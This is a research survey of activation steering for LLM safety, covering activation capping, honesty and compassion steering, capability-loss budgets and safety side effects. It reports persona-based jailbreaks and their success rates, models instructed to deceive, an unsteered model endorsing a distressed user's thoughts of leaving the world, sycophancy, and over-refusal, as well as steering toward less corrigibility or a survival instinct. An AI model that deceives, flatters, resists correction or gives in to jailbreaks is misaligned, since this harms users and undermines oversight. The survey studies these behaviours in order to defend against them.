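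Drift matters for safety only if a model behaves worse when it leaves the assistant's character. Lu and colleagues tested this by asking Qwen to play a role in one turn and then asking it a harmful question in the next, using 2,750 first turns and 440 questions. Harmful answers were more common when the first answer was farther from the assistant's end of the axis, but the correlations, between 0.39 and 0.52, leave most of the variation unexplained. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Harmful answers were very rare at the assistant's end, so holding a model there should prevent much of the harm, but it also restricts harmless characters.

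### Raising an activation to a minimum

Activation capping does this with a threshold τ. With v now scaled to length 1 and ⟨h, v⟩ for the projection of the activation h onto it, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Suppose the projection is 2 and τ is 5. Then min(2 − 5, 0) = −3, so the rule adds 3v and the projection rises to 5. If the projection is already 7, then min(7 − 5, 0) = 0 and nothing changes. Always adding 3v would have raised the second projection to 10.

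To set τ, Lu and colleagues measured projections in 912,000 answers, some from the default assistant and many from other characters, and tried several percentiles. The 25th percentile worked best, and it is also close to the average for the default assistant's answers. That average is lower than one would expect in a collection with so much role play.

This choice means that capping happens routinely. If the assistant's ordinary projections follow a bell curve centred on τ, half of them fall below it and get a push. Most of these pushes are small, and the average over all activations would be 0.4 standard deviations. A model deep in another character gets a much larger push.

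Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers (46 to 53) and 16 of Llama's 80 (56 to 71). Both ranges are later in the network than where most developers steer. The experiment did not include Gemma.

### What capping gained, and how firmly

Capping reduced harmful answers to the 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Lu and colleagues measured capability on IFEval, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and EQ-Bench. They included EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence, because they suspected that capping might weaken softer skills. They found no loss of performance overall, and some settings slightly improved some scores.

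The 60% reduction is relative to the unsteered rate. If that rate was between 65% and 89%, as in the earlier test, 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks still worked. AlphaSteer let through 2% to 8% of attacks, though on smaller models and different jailbreaks. Capping might also do worse against attacks that don't use a character, such as GCG, since there would be less to correct along the axis.

Lu and colleagues chose the cap and the layers by their scores on the same jailbreaks and benchmark questions whose results they then reported, which weakens the capability result more than the safety result. They tried four caps at many layer ranges, and the best score among so many settings is usually partly luck. Luck can't plausibly explain a 60% drop on 1,100 prompts, but it could hide a small loss of capability. For a model that solves 90% of 1,000 math problems, the standard error is about one point.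 When comparing settings, Lu and colleagues also added up the changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. The results are strong evidence against a collapse like those that always-on refusal steering caused, but only weak evidence against a loss of a point or two.

Testing on a fresh set of questions would easily settle this. The paper also reports case studies in which conversations were replayed with the same user messages and capping turned on. In one, a user came to believe that Qwen was conscious. The unsteered model called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while the capped model hedged and encouraged healthier behavior. In another, a user in distress spoke of leaving the world behind, and the unsteered Llama endorsed the idea. With capping, it recognized the distress and suggested contact with other people. These examples support the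 safety claim, but they don't test mathematics or knowledge.

Capping is most likely to damage a model's ability to play a character on request, which none of the four benchmarks measures. A novelist may want a rough, ironic narrator, for example, and that kind of voice moves a model away from the assistant's usual character. Capped Qwen still accepted the role of the insider-trading broker while redirecting or refusing the unethical requests, so capping doesn't eliminate role play entirely. How well a capped model writes fiction hasn't been tested.

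### Steering toward honesty and compassion

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared steering with thresholds to plain addition along the same direction. They instructed a model, through its system prompt, to deceive its user or to treat distressed users coldly, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. They found each direction by training a linear probe to separate the activations of good answers from those of bad ones.

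The probe also provides a threshold, m, the point along the direction where it switches from one label to the other. Let v̂ be the direction scaled to length 1 and ρ the projection of h onto it. Both of their new methods leave a token alone if ρ is at least m. Below m, they do the following:

- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves the activation to a fixed target s, so h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) reflects the activation across the threshold, so h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂. With α = 1, it ends up as far above m as it was below. A larger α sends it farther.

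The target s is the average projection of good answers plus a chosen number of standard deviations. The table shows what each rule does to three projections when the threshold is 5, the target is 8 and α is 1.

| Projection before steering | Plain addition of 3 | Capping at 5 | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 4.9 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| 7.0 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

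Capping is StMP with α = 1/2. With α = 3, one of the settings Herbster and colleagues used, StMP pushes six times as far as capping at the same threshold.

In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, a deceptive system prompt lowered Llama 3.3 70B's honesty score from 92 to 11 out of 100, and StTP and StMP each raised it back to 84. A cold system prompt lowered the compassion score from 80 to 30, which StTP raised to 75 and StMP to 71. A judge model gave these scores on 40 new prompts for each trait.

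A revised version applies the honesty direction in situations that differ from its training examples. These include MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, and Among Us, a party game in which hidden impostors win by deceiving the rest of the crew. Herbster and colleagues also added a toxicity test, which uses a separate direction. All results are for Llama 3.3 70B.

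| Measure | Unsteered | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty on MASK (%) | 53.6 | 81.2 | 75.5 |
| Honesty on MASK after fine-tuning on risky financial data (%) | 46.2 | 79.4 | 74.6 |
| Among Us games won by the crew, impostors steered (%) | 49 | 95 | 80 |
| Non-toxicity under an abusive system prompt (0–100) | 19.6 | 83.1 | 79.0 |

The second row is particularly encouraging because the direction, computed on the original model, still worked after a change to the weights made the model less honest. The Among Us row can also be read as a loss of capability, since an impostor that can't lie has lost the skill the game requires.

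### Why StTP lost 16 points on MMLU

StTP produced larger gains than StMP in all four tests but reduced capability much more. With honesty steering on Llama, StTP lowered the MMLU score by 16 points, while StMP kept it within about 3 points of the unsteered model's. The first version of the paper reported losses of about 3 points or less for all the methods.

Herbster and colleagues trace the loss to neutral tokens, such as those in ordinary exam questions. In Llama, the activations of these tokens lie around or below the honesty threshold, so StTP treats many of them as dishonest. The probe learned to separate honest answers from deceptive ones, so there was no particular reason to expect it to place neutral tokens on the honest side.

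The formulas may explain why StMP does less damage with the same threshold. In the first table, a token at 4.9 is barely below the threshold, yet StTP moves it to 8. StMP moves it only to 5.1, and would move it only to 5.5 with α = 3. StTP therefore makes large changes to harmless tokens when the threshold is misplaced, while StMP makes large changes only to tokens far below the threshold.

In Qwen3.6-27B, StTP lost at most about 0.6 points on MMLU under honesty steering and about 2.5 under compassion steering. This suggests that the position of Llama's threshold caused its loss, and that steering toward honesty doesn't inherently reduce capability much.

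StMP may reduce capability less than StTP partly because it steers more weakly. It gained 22 points on MASK, compared with 28 for StTP. Still, StTP's extra 6 points of honesty don't seem worth losing about 13 more points on MMLU. A fairer comparison would weaken StTP until both methods gained equally on MASK.

Herbster and colleagues chose the settings that maximized the trait score while keeping coherence at 90% or more of its normal level. They did not use MMLU to choose settings, as the capping experiment did, so their MMLU results are free of that selection effect. The results also show that coherence is a poor safeguard against lost capability. The judge scored it on fluency, logic and relevance, and a model can write fluently while getting many more exam questions wrong.

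In longer conversations, Llama repeated itself more from turn to turn with plain addition than with either threshold method, and least with StMP. With plain addition, its coherence also declined over ten turns of compassion steering.

### Steering against harmful traits

A developer can also push a model away from a bad trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait such as sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or hallucination. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), the method uses system prompts to make the model show or avoid the trait, then takes the difference in means between the two sets of answers at each layer as the vector.

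The developer can subtract the vector while the model runs, which is ordinary steering, or add it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, which is preventative steering. In preventative steering, the added vector already supplies the trait during training, so the weights don't need to change as much to produce it.

The inventors of preventative steering recommend it because it preserves MMLU accuracy, according to *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026). This suggests that subtracting the vector at run time reduces capability more, as one would expect, since subtraction changes every activation, even on questions unrelated to flattery. But when Tang and colleagues tested preventative steering on three models with sycophancy and hallucination vectors, it still changed how the models handled refusals, by an amount that depended on the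 trait. Earlier checks measured only capability and would have missed this.

### Is it the direction or the threshold?

The best evidence comes from the toxicity test, because Herbster and colleagues used one direction with and without a threshold. Plain addition at a strength of 3 raised Llama's non-toxicity score to 85, slightly higher than either threshold method. But on AlpacaEval, where 50% means no loss, the judge preferred the steered model's answers only 6% of the time. Even at a strength of 1, the rate was 37%. With StTP it stayed between 44% and 51% at every strength, and with StMP between 49% and 53%. (They measured toxicity at layer 26 and AlpacaEval at layer 29, so the figures don't describe exactly the same setting.)

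A rate of 6% is about as bad as the 3.5% to 10.4% that Sheng and colleagues measured when they added a refusal vector to every prompt. Their own method, AlphaSteer, steers toward refusal selectively and loses very little capability. So steering in either kind of direction can reduce capability a lot when it is always on and only a little when it is selective. This suggests that selectivity is the main reason for the smaller loss, although the models and methods differ.

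*PERSONA* (2026) reports a similar result without using a fixed threshold. Its method predicts how strongly to steer a model's personality for each input. On MMLU questions, the predicted strengths were near zero, and scores stayed the same or rose slightly.

Plain steering along the Assistant Axis also seems to reduce capability. Lu and colleagues ran their capability benchmarks only with capping, so the size of the loss is unknown, but at high strengths plain steering made some of Qwen's answers to jailbreaks nonsensical. Capping a refusal direction in the same models, and adding the Assistant Axis at every token, would better show whether the choice of direction or the use of capping explains the benchmark results.

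The direction still matters in two ways. First, it determines where ordinary text lies relative to the threshold. Coding questions keep a model near the assistant's end of the axis, where capping changes little, but exam questions in Llama lie close to the honesty threshold, where StTP changes a lot. Second, it determines what happens when steering acts on a harmless prompt by mistake. A push toward refusal can leave the user with no answer, while a push toward the assistant's usual character will more often produce an ordinary answer, which is a loss mainly for users who asked the model to play a different character.

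## Which capabilities are lost when the permitted loss is fixed in advance?

The capabilities lost are mostly the ones that the limit doesn't cover. When a developer limits the loss on a few multiple-choice benchmarks, scores on those benchmarks usually hold up on new questions, but math scores can still fall by much more than the limit. A strict limit also allows little steering, partly because ordinary benchmarks have too few questions to show that a loss is smaller than one point.

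In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose a steering strength largely for its effect on behavior, then measured the damage to capability. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Deepanshu Raj proposes a behavior–capability frontier that instead fixes the permitted damage first.

### Setting a loss budget

Raj steered four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The directions are differences in means for seven behaviors: refusal, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), sycophancy, hallucination, a survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and cooperation with other AI systems. Steering each behavior up and down in each model gives 4 × 7 × 2 = 56 cases.

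The loss budget, ε, is 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, and it applies to three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science exam questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). The layer is already fixed at this stage, because the sweep chooses it by the effect on behavior alone. For each strength λ and each benchmark k, let Lₖ(λ) be the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. The selection rule considers only the worst benchmark:

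C(λ) = the smallest of the three values Lₖ(λ)

A steering strength λ stays within the permitted loss if C(λ) ≥ −ε. Among these strengths, Raj selects the one with the largest effect on the behavior. Zero is always an option, so the rule can result in no steering.

Suppose the measured changes are −0.5, −0.2 and +0.1 points, and each could be off by 1.5 points. The lower ends are −2.0, −1.7 and −1.4, so C, the lowest of these, is −2.0. This steering strength is allowed when the permitted loss is 3 points but not when it is 1 point, even though the worst measured loss is 0.5 points.

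Raj changed nothing after this choice and did not try another setting if the chosen one failed. The final test used new examples of each behavior and new benchmark questions: 1,500 from MMLU, 1,172 from ARC-Challenge and 1,500 from HellaSwag. A setting passed if the interval for its behavioral gain was entirely above zero and all three capability intervals were entirely above −ε. In the activation capping experiment, by contrast, the reported scores came from the same questions used to choose the settings.

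### How many settings passed

| Loss budget | Cases with no steering | Cases with steering | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 (77%) |

The percentages have different denominators. As a share of all 56 cases, the rule found a setting that passed in 16% with a budget of 1 point, 71% with 3 points and 77% with 5 points. Most of the improvement came from raising the budget from 1 point to 3.

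Most failures were capability losses larger than the permitted limit. The gain in the probability of the wanted answer averaged 0.125 on the examples used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. With a permitted loss of 1 point, 23 of the 24 steered cases kept their behavioral gain, but only 9 stayed within the limit on new questions. With a permitted loss of 3 points, 48 of 55 kept the gain and 44 stayed within the limit.

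The models differed, though not consistently. Mistral did best at a permitted loss of 1 point, where four of its five steered cases passed, and worst at 3 points, where eight of 14 passed. None of Llama 2's three steered cases passed at 1 point. These counts are too small to show much about which model is easiest to steer. The totals also reflect steering in general more than steering for safety, because half the cases push a behavior in the opposite direction, such as toward more sycophancy or less corrigibility.

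### Why a loss under one point is hard to demonstrate

It would be natural to conclude that steering nearly always costs more than a point. The results don't establish this, because 1,500 questions measure accuracy too coarsely. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

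The 95% margin of error is about 2.4 points for 65% accuracy on 1,500 questions (1.96 × √(0.2275 / 1,500)) and about 11 points for 75% accuracy on 64 questions.

These margins apply to a single score. The difference between two scores from separate sets of questions is less certain still, with margins of about 3.4 and 15 points. But the steered and unsteered models answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends comparing the two models question by question. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right carry any information about which is better. If these make up a share d of the total, the margin for the change in accuracy is roughly

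1.96 × √(d / n)

With 1,500 questions and d = 10%, the margin is 1.6 points, less than half the margin for separate sets of questions. Raj compares the models this way.

Even so, 1.6 points is more than the strictest budget allows. Consider a setting that does no net harm, so that the steered model gains as many questions as it loses. The lower end of its interval will typically be −1.96 × √(d / n). For this to stay above −1 point with 1,500 questions, d can be at most

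1,500 × (0.01 / 1.96)² ≈ 0.039

So the 1-point budget tends to reject any steering that changes whether more than about one answer in 26 is correct, even if the changes cancel out. At 3 points, the limit on d is nine times higher, about 35%, which explains much of the jump from 24 steered cases to 55. (These figures treat Lₖ as the lower end of a two-sided interval.)

The same arithmetic makes the final test hard to pass. A harmless setting at the 1-point limit would pass on any one benchmark about half the time, and on all three about one time in eight if the results were independent. The rule also picks the strongest steering that seems to fit the limit, so it favors settings that did well by luck on the selection questions, and that luck doesn't carry over to new questions. Raj accepts that the low pass rate at 1 point may be partly due to cautious intervals rather than real losses.

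More questions would settle the matter, but the number required is large. Singh (2026) calculates it in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* for models whose weights are stored at lower precision. If compression causes no real change in a model's accuracy on MMLU, an evaluation typically needs 962 questions to have an 80% chance of confirming that the model is within 3 points of the original. It needs 2,164 questions for a margin of 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point. These numbers assume that the two models differ on 14% of the questions, which is typical for compression. Steering may change more answers or fewer, but 1,500 questions are probably enough for a 3-point budget and too few for a 1-point budget.

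### Losses outside the protected benchmarks

Raj then ran the settings chosen at the 3-point budget on two tests that played no part in the selection. On GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark, accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average, more than three times the budget. On WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopedia text, perplexity rose by 6.6%, which means next-token predictions got worse.

The math test has only 64 questions, so the size of the loss in any one case is very uncertain. If steering makes a model miss 10 questions it used to solve and solve 4 it used to miss, its score falls by 6 questions, or 9.4 points, with a margin of error of about 11.5 points, so noise alone could explain the drop. If the model instead misses 6 questions it used to solve and gains none, the drop is the same but the margin is only about 7.5 points, so noise is unlikely to explain it.

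The interval lay entirely below zero in 14 of the 56 cases and included zero in the other 42. If steering had no effect on math, chance alone would typically put only one or two intervals entirely below zero, so the loss is almost certainly real in at least some cases. The average is less precise than it would be with 56 independent experiments, because every case uses the same 64 questions and the 14 cases for each model share one unsteered score.

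A few heavily steered cases may account for much of the average loss. In Llama 3.1, the correlation between the relative dose and the math loss is 0.82 when computed from the values but 0.49 from the ranks. A gap like this often means that a few extreme points dominate. Perplexity rises more consistently with the dose, with a rank correlation of 0.82 over all 56 cases.

One reason MMLU holds up when GSM8K doesn't is that the rule selected settings for their MMLU scores. Another is how the benchmarks are scored. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, point out that a model needs only one computation to pick a letter on MMLU, so steering that acts on the newest token can affect only that computation. When they steered this way, MMLU accuracy was flat at every strength. When they also steered at every token of the question, it fell from 80% to 36%. They therefore replaced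 MMLU with GSM8K as their main test of capability, because GSM8K requires a model to write out a solution, and steering acts on every token of it.

Raj starts steering at the beginning of the model's answer, so the same explanation probably applies. It would also fit the results on the three protected benchmarks. HellaSwag is the only one that scores a whole sequence of tokens, and it frequently had the lowest bound in Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, but in Llama 3.1 MMLU had the lowest bound more often. A developer whose model writes long answers should therefore include at least one benchmark that requires long answers among the protected ones.

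Benchmark scores also depend on the rule for extracting those answers. Singh found that changing how the final number was extracted from the same model output moved GSM8K accuracy from 23% to 57%. Steering can change how a model formats an answer, so its score under a strict rule can then fall even if its mathematical ability hasn't. Raj used a flexible rule, which should reduce this problem.

A second method with limits fixed in advance shows a similar shift, with the loss appearing mostly in perplexity rather than MMLU accuracy. *LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) steers only selected parts of the attention step, along directions tied to words related to the behavior. It considers only strengths at which MMLU accuracy stays at 99% or more of its original value and perplexity at most doubles. In a 7-billion-parameter chat model from DeepSeek, steering against sycophancy lowered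 the sycophancy score from 57.0 to 14.9. MMLU accuracy fell only from 51.4% to 51.3%, but perplexity rose from 10.7 to 20.4, close to the permitted limit. Steering against toxicity in Llama 8B left MMLU unchanged and raised perplexity from 9.4 to 14.3. It is unclear whether users would notice worse answers at these levels, but an evaluation that used only MMLU would have found almost no loss.

### Why "no significant drop" does not show preservation

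The 42 cases with no clear decrease on GSM8K are not 42 cases in which steering preserved mathematical ability. Suppose the steered and unsteered models differ on 20% of the 64 questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss, the true loss must be about

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.20 / 64) ≈ 0.16

or 16 points. The test would miss a real loss of 10 points more often than not. Miller works through a comparable example with an ordinary sample size and finds that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions.

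Halsey (2025) reminds biologists in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a conventional significance test can give evidence against the assumption that nothing changed, but not for it. A study with few questions will rarely find a significant loss, so if "no significant loss" were taken to mean that capability was preserved, the weakest studies would produce the most reassuring results.

To show that a capability is preserved, a researcher has to state before the test how large a loss would be acceptable. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends using a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the whole 95% interval for the change lies above that limit. Raj applies this test to the three protected benchmarks. A small sample makes preservation harder to claim, because it widens the interval and makes it more likely to cross the limit.

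Studies rarely fix the permitted loss in advance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found none that had stated a numerical limit in advance. Work on steering has the same weakness. The AlphaSteer experiments also use 100 questions per math benchmark, so a single score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points.

A model's answers can also change while its score stays the same. Singh found 145 comparisons in which the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, and in 128 of these the two models got different questions right. Someone who relies on the model for a particular kind of question could therefore get more wrong answers after compression.

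### Was the behavioral gain real?

Accepting a loss of capability makes sense only if steering achieves something. To check that the learned directions matter, Raj compared each of the 109 distinct steered settings with 20 examples of each of three kinds of control:

- random directions of the same length
- directions computed after randomly swapping the labels within pairs of examples
- random directions with a strength that changes the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by about as much as the real direction does. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

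The real directions raised the probability of the wanted option by 0.124 on average. The average effect of each kind of control was within 0.014 of zero in every model.

This average is weaker evidence than it appears, because a random direction is about as likely to push against a behavior as toward it. The average would therefore be close to zero even if individual controls had sizable effects. A more informative measure is how often the real direction beat the 97.5th percentile of its controls. It did so in 96% of settings against random directions, 84% against KL-matched directions and 73% against directions from swapped labels. In Llama 3.1, it beat the swapped-label controls in only 53% of settings. The learned direction clearly matters in most settings, but some directions built from mislabeled examples also steer fairly well. The control experiments measured only the target behavior,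 so they don't show whether steering in a random direction would have damaged mathematics as much.

All of these gains were measured by which of two options the model chose. The gain for refusal did not carry over to written answers, where the judge model's average rating was 2.51 out of 4 with steering toward refusal and 2.62 without steering. Steering away from refusal lowered the rating to 2.25. A ceiling doesn't explain the missing gain, since the unsteered rating had room to rise. The ratings cover 24 prompts per behavior in each model, at the settings chosen for the 3-point budget.

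Sycophancy transferred much better. Its average rating was 1.35 with steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering toward it. Steering in either direction raised the hallucination rating from 1.86 to about 2.08. The counts of successful settings therefore overstate what a developer would gain in practice. A developer who steered for refusal would risk reducing the model's mathematical ability without making it more cautious.

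Steering can also keep a model from ending its written answers, a failure that multiple-choice questions can't detect. When Raj steered Llama 3.1 away from refusal, 7 of its 24 answers were still unfinished after 4,096 tokens, as were 5 of 24 when it was steered toward hallucination. Raj excluded these prompts from the ratings in every condition, so the ratings cover only answers that ended.

### The same strength under changed prompts

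A developer who sets a steering strength once will then use it on prompts that look different from the ones used for tuning. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, built a benchmark around this situation. They choose the strength on separate calibration data, keep it fixed, and apply three requirements:

1. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the probability of the wanted option must reach 0.70 and rise by at least 0.15. There are also requirements on accuracy and on how much the effect varies.
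2. Average accuracy on four capability benchmarks, including MMLU, may fall by at most 2 points.
3. Under six changed conditions, the probability of the wanted option must stay at 80% or more of its ordinary value. The conditions include an assigned role, a translation into Chinese and Base64 encoding.

The researchers set these limits in advance, as Raj did, but they chose the steering strength based only on its effect on behavior. They checked capability afterwards, and only on ordinary prompts. The table gives their results for refusal with two ways of computing the direction.

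| Model and estimator | Probability of refusing option | Capability change (points) | Lowest share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, difference in means | 0.65 → 0.77 | +1.50 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 7B, linear probe | 0.65 → 0.77 | −11.25 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B, difference in means | 0.67 → 0.75 | −0.50 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 13B, linear probe | 0.67 → 0.75 | −6.00 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, difference in means | 0.62 → 0.66 | −1.75 | 0.76 |
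| Qwen2.5 7B, linear probe | 0.62 → 0.65 | −7.25 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 7B, difference in means | 0.42 → 0.58 | +0.25 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 7B, linear probe | 0.42 → 0.64 | −5.25 | 0.72 |

None of the eight combinations met the first requirement. Most raised the probability by too little, and in Gemma the probability was too low to begin with. Difference in means kept capability within 2 points in all four models, while the linear probe exceeded the permitted loss in all four. The comparison is particularly fair in the two Llama models, because both estimators raised refusal by the same amount. In Llama 2 7B, the linear probe reduced capability by 11 points and difference in means did not reduce it. The choice of estimator can therefore matter more for capability than the amount of behavioral change.

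The capability requirement is looser than Raj's in one respect, because it uses an average, which can hide a loss on one benchmark. Difference in means passes in Qwen2.5 with an average loss of 1.75 points, even though the model's accuracy on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, fell from 78% to 74%. A rule based on the worst benchmark would have rejected it. The capability tests are also all multiple-choice, so they could miss the kind of damage to written solutions that Raj found on GSM8K.

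Only Gemma with difference in means met the third requirement, and this pass means very little. On encoded questions, the probability of the refusing option was between 0.46 and 0.51 for every combination, which is close to guessing between two options. Llama 2 7B fell from 0.77 to 0.51, retaining 66%, while Gemma fell from 0.58 to 0.48, retaining 83%. Gemma passed because steering had achieved less before the questions were encoded. The low scores may not reflect a failure of steering, since a model that can't read an encoded question would also guess. Comparing the steered and unsteered models on the same changed prompts would separate these explanations.

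## Does steering for one safety aim weaken another?

Steering for one safety aim often weakens another. Steering a model to refuse fewer harmless requests makes it easier to jailbreak, and steering against hallucination can change its political answers. Scores for knowledge and reasoning usually change much less, so an evaluation that includes only tests like MMLU will miss most of these effects.

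### Measuring nine kinds of behavior at once

Siu and colleagues built their benchmark, SteeringSafety, to find such side effects. It uses 18 datasets to measure nine kinds of behavior: refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behavior such as flattery, reasoning, honesty about facts, and moral and political judgment. They compared five methods, steering Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B toward one aim at a time and measuring all the other behaviors as well.

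| Method | How it finds the direction | How it changes activations |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference in means | Removes the component along the direction at every layer |
| ACE | Difference in means | Resets that component to its average on the contrasting examples, at one layer |
| CAA | Difference in means on multiple-choice questions | Adds the direction at one layer, after the instruction |
| PCA | First principal component | Adds the direction at one layer |
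| LAT | First principal component of differences between randomly paired activations | Adds a direction at each of several layers |

Two formulas summarize the results. With y for the unsteered score on a dataset and y′ for the steered score, both between 0 and 1, they are

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y) over the datasets for the targeted behavior

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all the other datasets)

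Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. Raising a score from 0.60 to 0.70 gives 0.25, and so does raising one from 0.90 to 0.925. Entanglement is the typical size of the changes in other scores. If three other scores change by 0, +2 and −10 points, entanglement is √(104 / 3), or about 5.9 points. Squaring gives large changes extra weight and removes the sign, so a 10-point improvement would count the same as the 10-point loss. High entanglement therefore shows that steering changed other behaviors, but not necessarily for the worse.

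### Less hallucination, different politics

Steering against hallucination worked in some models and not in others. Siu and colleagues distinguish intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts text the user supplied, from extrinsic hallucination, which has no support in the supplied text or the training data. On the extrinsic test, CAA and PCA improved Llama's accuracy by roughly 50% over the unsteered model, but no method made much difference in Gemma or Qwen. Averaged over both kinds, all five methods reduced hallucination in Llama and Qwen, but four of the five increased it in Gemma. Gemma did better with conditional steering, which cut hallucination by 54.5% on prompts whose supplied text contradicts itself.

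Steering against bias produced smaller but steadier gains, with effectiveness always below 20%. The unsteered models already scored well on these tests, so only the harder cases may have been left to improve.

The side effects fell mostly on social behavior and on moral and political judgment. Entanglement for these exceeded 10 points in Llama and was about 5 points in the other two models. The largest loss in any experiment was 76%, on a social behavior, but some of the experiments removed refusal to test how easily a model can be broken. Successful steering against hallucination usually had few side effects, and PCA improved some of Llama's social behaviors. These measurements are rough, because each social behavior has only about 110 test prompts and GPT-4o's judgments, which were used for scoring, match human ratings only moderately well.

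Steering for one safety aim sometimes weakened another. Even with conditional steering, when Siu and colleagues steered Llama against intrinsic hallucination, the model became partly jailbroken, much more willing to agree with toxic statements, and worse at moral questions. Steering against bias changed hallucination rates in Gemma and Qwen. In Qwen, conditional steering that reduced stereotyped answers could also make the model agree with more toxic statements, which is another kind of bias.

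Steering against intrinsic hallucination made Gemma agree more often with left-leaning opinions and Llama with right-leaning ones. Siu and colleagues' paper reports shifts of up to 25% to the right and 28% to the left, but its abstract on the conference website gives 21% and 19%. Some of this may reflect changes in how many questions the models validly answered rather than changes of opinion. Llama gave invalid answers to two-thirds of the political questions and Gemma to about a third, compared with 0.1% for Qwen. If an invalid answer counts as not agreeing with the left, steering that only makes Llama give more valid answers would look like a move to the left.

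### Why reasoning scores barely moved

Entanglement for reasoning averaged less than 2 points for every steering aim. Amplifying refusal, however, cut Phi-3 Mini's MMLU score nearly in half and reduced Gemma's GSM8K score to zero. These results seem to conflict, but the experiments differ in several ways.

Siu and colleagues chose not to amplify refusal because earlier work had shown that it makes models refuse everything, and because the unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful prompts. Their results therefore can't show how amplifying refusal would have affected reasoning.

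They also limited the steering strength. Each direction has length 1, and the methods that add a direction multiply it by a whole number from −3 to 3. How strongly this steers a model depends on the length of its activation vectors. O'Brien and colleagues ruined Llama 3.1's GSM8K score by clamping a refusal feature at 3, so if that feature's vector also had length 1, a limit of 3 would not by itself have prevented the damage.

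Screening the candidate settings probably matters more. Siu and colleagues tried each setting on harmless instructions and compared the probabilities for the first token of the answer with and without steering. They discarded any setting whose average KL divergence was above 0.1. For example, a shift from 90% and 10% on two tokens to 72% and 28% is a divergence of about 0.1. A vector strong enough to make a model refuse harmless instructions would change the first token of most answers, so it would fail this check. Without the screening, entanglement often more than doubled for steering against hallucination.

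Finally, the main reasoning tests, GPQA and ARC-Challenge, are multiple-choice. Raj found that scores on such tests can hold steady while written solutions to math problems get worse. SteeringSafety doesn't test written math, so the low figure applies to gentle, screened steering tested on multiple-choice questions.

### Fewer needless refusals, weaker resistance to jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied steering that makes models refuse fewer harmless requests. A good method should change only that, a property they call specificity, and they divide it into three kinds:

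- General specificity means keeping unrelated abilities. They measured fluency, MMLU and GSM8K.
- Control specificity means keeping a closely related behavior that should not change, in this case the refusal of plainly worded harmful requests.
- Robust specificity means keeping that related behavior when conditions change, in this case when the harmful request comes with a jailbreak.

Goyal and Daumé tested five methods on four models: difference in means, a linear probe, a trained vector, ReFT-r1 and Surgical. ReFT-r1 combines a probe with a trained vector, and Surgical, by Wang and colleagues, removes a cleaned false-refusal direction. To protect proper refusals, Goyal and Daumé included refused harmful requests among the examples of wanted behavior; Surgical has its own safeguard. They chose the steering strength that best separated harmless from harmful requests on a validation set, which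 contained no jailbreaks.

The table gives percentages before and after steering with difference in means. The first column covers harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The jailbreak column covers 2,500 prompts, made by combining 25 jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Harmless prompts answered | MMLU | Safe response to plain harmful requests | Safe response to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
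| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Resistance to jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 points. Safety on plain harmful requests changed much less, ranging from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 5. A developer who tested only plain requests would have concluded that steering barely reduced safety.

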